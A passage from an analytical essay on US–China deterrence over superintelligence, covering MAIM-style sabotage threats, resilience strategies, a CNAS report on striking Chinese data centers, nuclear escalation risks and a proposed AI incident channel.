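Poor visibility could also lead a state to misjudge its rival's progress and attack too early, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself, and that MAIM at least includes inspections to reduce it. They also think espionage is easy for now because most AI laboratories have lax security. Their point about the source of the danger is fair, but a threat is still a poor way to get compliance if the state making it can't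 tell whether its rival has complied.

Delaney points out that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race might even want AI laboratories to avoid the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what the laboratories are doing. But weaker security could also let in criminals and smaller states.

Critics also doubt that a state would carry out the threat. Peter Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when they seem to be only months apart. Without that prospect, neither has much reason to risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which fully automated its AI research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one. Another critic, David Abecassis, suggested that this might happen within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years.

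It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. One rough estimate is that even extensive attacks on computing hardware would delay a large country's program by one to five years, partly because its government could take over the surviving chips. Rehman and colleagues argue that a rival might therefore ignore even a believable threat, because it would lose the program either way, and halting would leave it about as badly off as being attacked.

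Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat might not stop a determined rival, but could push it away from the most dangerous kind of research or make it spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on AI. This is their best reply, because a government gives up much less by changing its methods than by abandoning the project. But a threat aimed at methods is also harder to enforce, since a satellite can see a data center but not the method its researchers are using.

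### Resilience instead of sabotage

*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against weapons that a rival might develop quickly with AI. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller work at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, and Mueller also co-wrote the 2025 criticism of MAIM.

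The idea draws on the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, made a surprise attack less attractive and gave their owner less reason to launch in a hurry, because some would survive the attack. Spare data centers could have a similar effect. A government that could lose one site and carry on would have less to fear from a strike nearby, so it would be less likely to panic, but also less likely to give way.

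*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival fortified its project, refused to negotiate and ignored milder sabotage, other states would have good evidence of its hostile intentions. China could interpret a program of resilience in much the same way.

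Which approach is better depends largely on how much a state gains by building superintelligence first. If it would let one country disarm all the others, spare data centers would not save the loser. If the advantage were smaller or slow to arrive, a country could probably tolerate its rival's lead, and sabotage would not be worth the risk of war. Nobody has built superintelligence, so both sides of this argument are guessing.

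### What Stokes proposed

Most of this debate took place among specialists until August 2026, when *Superpowers and AGI* put strikes on Chinese data centers in the news. The report was published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, worked on national security in the Obama administration.

The report's summary recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first, but it doesn't mention bombing. The more alarming language comes from elsewhere in the report, as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. There, Stokes writes about sabotage through infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not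 provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missile and bomb attacks "the final option" and the most dangerous one.

Stokes wants the government to take the option of bombing China seriously, including strikes before China has AGI. He isn't recommending it, though TechRadar's headline makes it sound that way. At an online event on 3 September, he said agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The strikes he has in mind would hit the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, so they would not be demonstrations.

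RAND already runs similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which participants faced an imagined AI crisis, with someone playing the national security adviser. An exercise can show which facts officials would be missing, though participants risk nothing when they order a strike.

CNAS also cautions that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. It adds that AGI is not the main goal of China's AI community, at least so far. A government that does not think it is racing toward AGI may have trouble understanding what a warning shot is meant to make it stop.

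William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said that striking data centers over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His point about future use is particularly strong against a preventive strike, which would have to come before anyone knew what the Chinese system could do.

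Chinese commentators were angry. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Communist Party-controlled newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism." It noted that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later worked in the White House, and raised the concern that the idea could become policy in the same way. The news site Guancha (2026) reported criticism that the proposal justified attacking Chinese infrastructure with a technology that doesn't exist yet, and would push technological competition toward a shooting war.

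Neither article is an official statement or covers how Beijing would respond to a strike, but they show how easily Chinese readers could take a think tank's contingency planning as a sign of what Washington intends. Talk of striking before China has done anything in particular also weakens assurance, because it suggests that China might be attacked however it behaves.

### How the United States and China differ from Israel and Iran

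Israel could expect to survive Iran's response, because Iran's April salvo had caused little damage and Iran had no nuclear weapons, while most experts believe that Israel does. By contrast, China and the United States are both nuclear-armed. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 warheads, and the United States has several thousand. China also has many conventional missiles that can hit American bases in Japan and Guam. Most Chinese and American data centers are on home soil, which the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

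Fear of nuclear war might also make the victim hold back. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, and a Chinese government might decide that one radar was not worth the risk. But it could also destroy an American radar in return, expecting Washington to hold back for the same reason. Neither government has much reason to stop first if it expects the other to stop.

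Through years of drone attacks, explosions and assassinations, Israel and Iran had also learned roughly what each other would tolerate, and Israel made the Isfahan strike look partly like those earlier attacks. The United States and China are used to hacking and spying on each other, but they have no such history of bombing each other's territory. Even during the Korean War, when their armies were fighting, American leaders rejected proposals to extend the bombing to China. A missile strike could not pass as routine the way a cyberattack could. TechRadar quotes Stokes as saying that bombing "would cross a major threshold."

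Denial might work for China's government, which controls its news media at least as tightly as Iran's does. After Chinese and Indian troops fought on their disputed border in June 2020, India quickly announced that it had lost 20 soldiers. China waited eight months before saying that four of its own had died, which probably made it easier to let the matter rest. It might handle a burned radar in a remote province the same way. The American government could not hide a missile strike near a data center in Virginia, where thousands of people would hear it and many would film it.

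China has sometimes chosen not to fight even after a public attack. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts, but it did not retaliate by force. Washington said the bombing was a mistake, apologized and later paid compensation. A state that fires a warning shot can't offer the same explanation, because the warning only works if the rival believes the strike was deliberate.

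The last difference is that Israel was responding to an attack, so Iran could treat the strike as the end of an exchange. A strike meant to slow an AI project would not be a response to an earlier attack, so the victim would be the one with a reason to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. They concede that few people see it that way yet, and a government that thinks it is building a data center is unlikely to agree that it attacked first.

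A war over Taiwan might provide the earlier attack, and Delaney suggests that strikes on American AI sites would then seem less outlandish. But a strike on a single radar would be much harder to recognize as a message during a war.

### A radar strike and China's nuclear forces

The Isfahan radar protected nuclear facilities, but not nuclear weapons. In China, air defenses that protect a data center may also protect missiles. China has national computing hubs and nuclear missile silo fields in both Gansu and Inner Mongolia, although the hubs and silos are hundreds of kilometers apart. An air force would start with the radars and air-defense batteries in its way whether it wanted to destroy the silos with conventional weapons or threaten a data center.

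MAIM's advice to build data centers in remote places could make this worse, because governments tend to put nuclear missiles in remote places too. Cheyenne, Wyoming, already has large data centers close to an Air Force base that operates about 150 nuclear missiles. Keeping data centers away from cities would save lives if someone attacked the data centers, but planners would also have to keep them away from missile silos.

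Suppose an American missile destroys a radar in western China. The local commander doesn't know whether more missiles are coming or whether the aircraft that fired it carries nuclear weapons, since a B-2 can carry conventional or nuclear ones. He might send mobile missiles out of their bases so that they would survive an attack. American satellites would detect the move, and because the missiles would also leave their bases before firing, Washington might raise its own alert level. Each government's effort to protect itself would make it look more threatening to the other.

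Losing the radar would also make it harder to find out what was happening. To use invented numbers, suppose Chinese officers think there is a 10 percent chance that any such strike is the start of a campaign against their nuclear forces. If it is only a demonstration, they will certainly see no second attack in the next ten minutes. If it is a campaign, and their other radars work well, there is only a 20 percent chance that they will see no second attack in that time.

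- With good radar coverage: (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 2 percent
- With poor coverage, so that they would miss a campaign 80 percent of the time: (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 8 percent

Ten minutes without a further attack would reassure officers whose radar still works, but would hardly reassure officers who have lost theirs. An 8 percent chance of losing the country's nuclear forces might be enough for the officers without radar to put missiles on alert. Destroying an engagement radar would blind them less than destroying a search radar, because an engagement radar covers a smaller area. That choice of target would reassure them only if they believed the attacker had made it for that reason.

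China would find it even harder to carry out such a strike on the United States. The Americans keep few air-defense batteries at home, and some of their most important radars watch for nuclear missiles. In their 2018 nuclear policy review, they said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on those warning systems. Delaney adds that China seems to have no way to strike the United States with a long-range missile that Americans would know was non-nuclear. One conventional warhead aimed at a field in Texas could look like a nuclear attack for most of its roughly half-hour flight.

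The May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, is partly reassuring because neither side used them. India struck sites that it linked to militants, then said the next day that it had hit air-defense radars in several places, including Lahore. The exchange continued after the radar strikes. By the time the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on the fourth day, India had also bombed an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and Pakistan had attacked Indian bases.

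### What a US–China channel could carry

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. On 25 September, after the two met again, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different name could mean that Beijing doesn't want to treat superintelligence as the main subject, or it may only reflect diplomatic taste.

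An incident channel could help most by clearing up confusion. If a data center's cooling failed during a tense week, perhaps because of a broken pump, Chinese officials could ask whether the Americans were responsible before retaliating. After a radar strike, Washington could say that no more missiles were coming. Beijing would have reason to doubt this, because a government planning a larger attack would say the same. The message would be more believable if American bombers were visibly back at their bases.

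Washington could also use the channel to make a private demand, as Robert Kennedy did when he met the Soviet ambassador in 1962. It could name the research it feared, say what inspection would satisfy it and offer the same limits on its own companies. China would learn more from this than from a strike on a radar, at far less risk. The strike's only advantage would be to prove that the United States was willing to use force, which a private demand would not do.

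Promises about the distant future would be the hardest to believe. Delaney doubts that the United States, before it had superintelligence, could bind itself in a way that would still hold afterwards, when no other country could make it keep its word. He mentions the possibility of building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to build a replacement without the same rule. He thinks Washington might not want to limit itself that much, and China would need a way to verify that the rule was there.

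Each government would also have to answer when the other called. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the American and Chinese defense ministers, but China declined.
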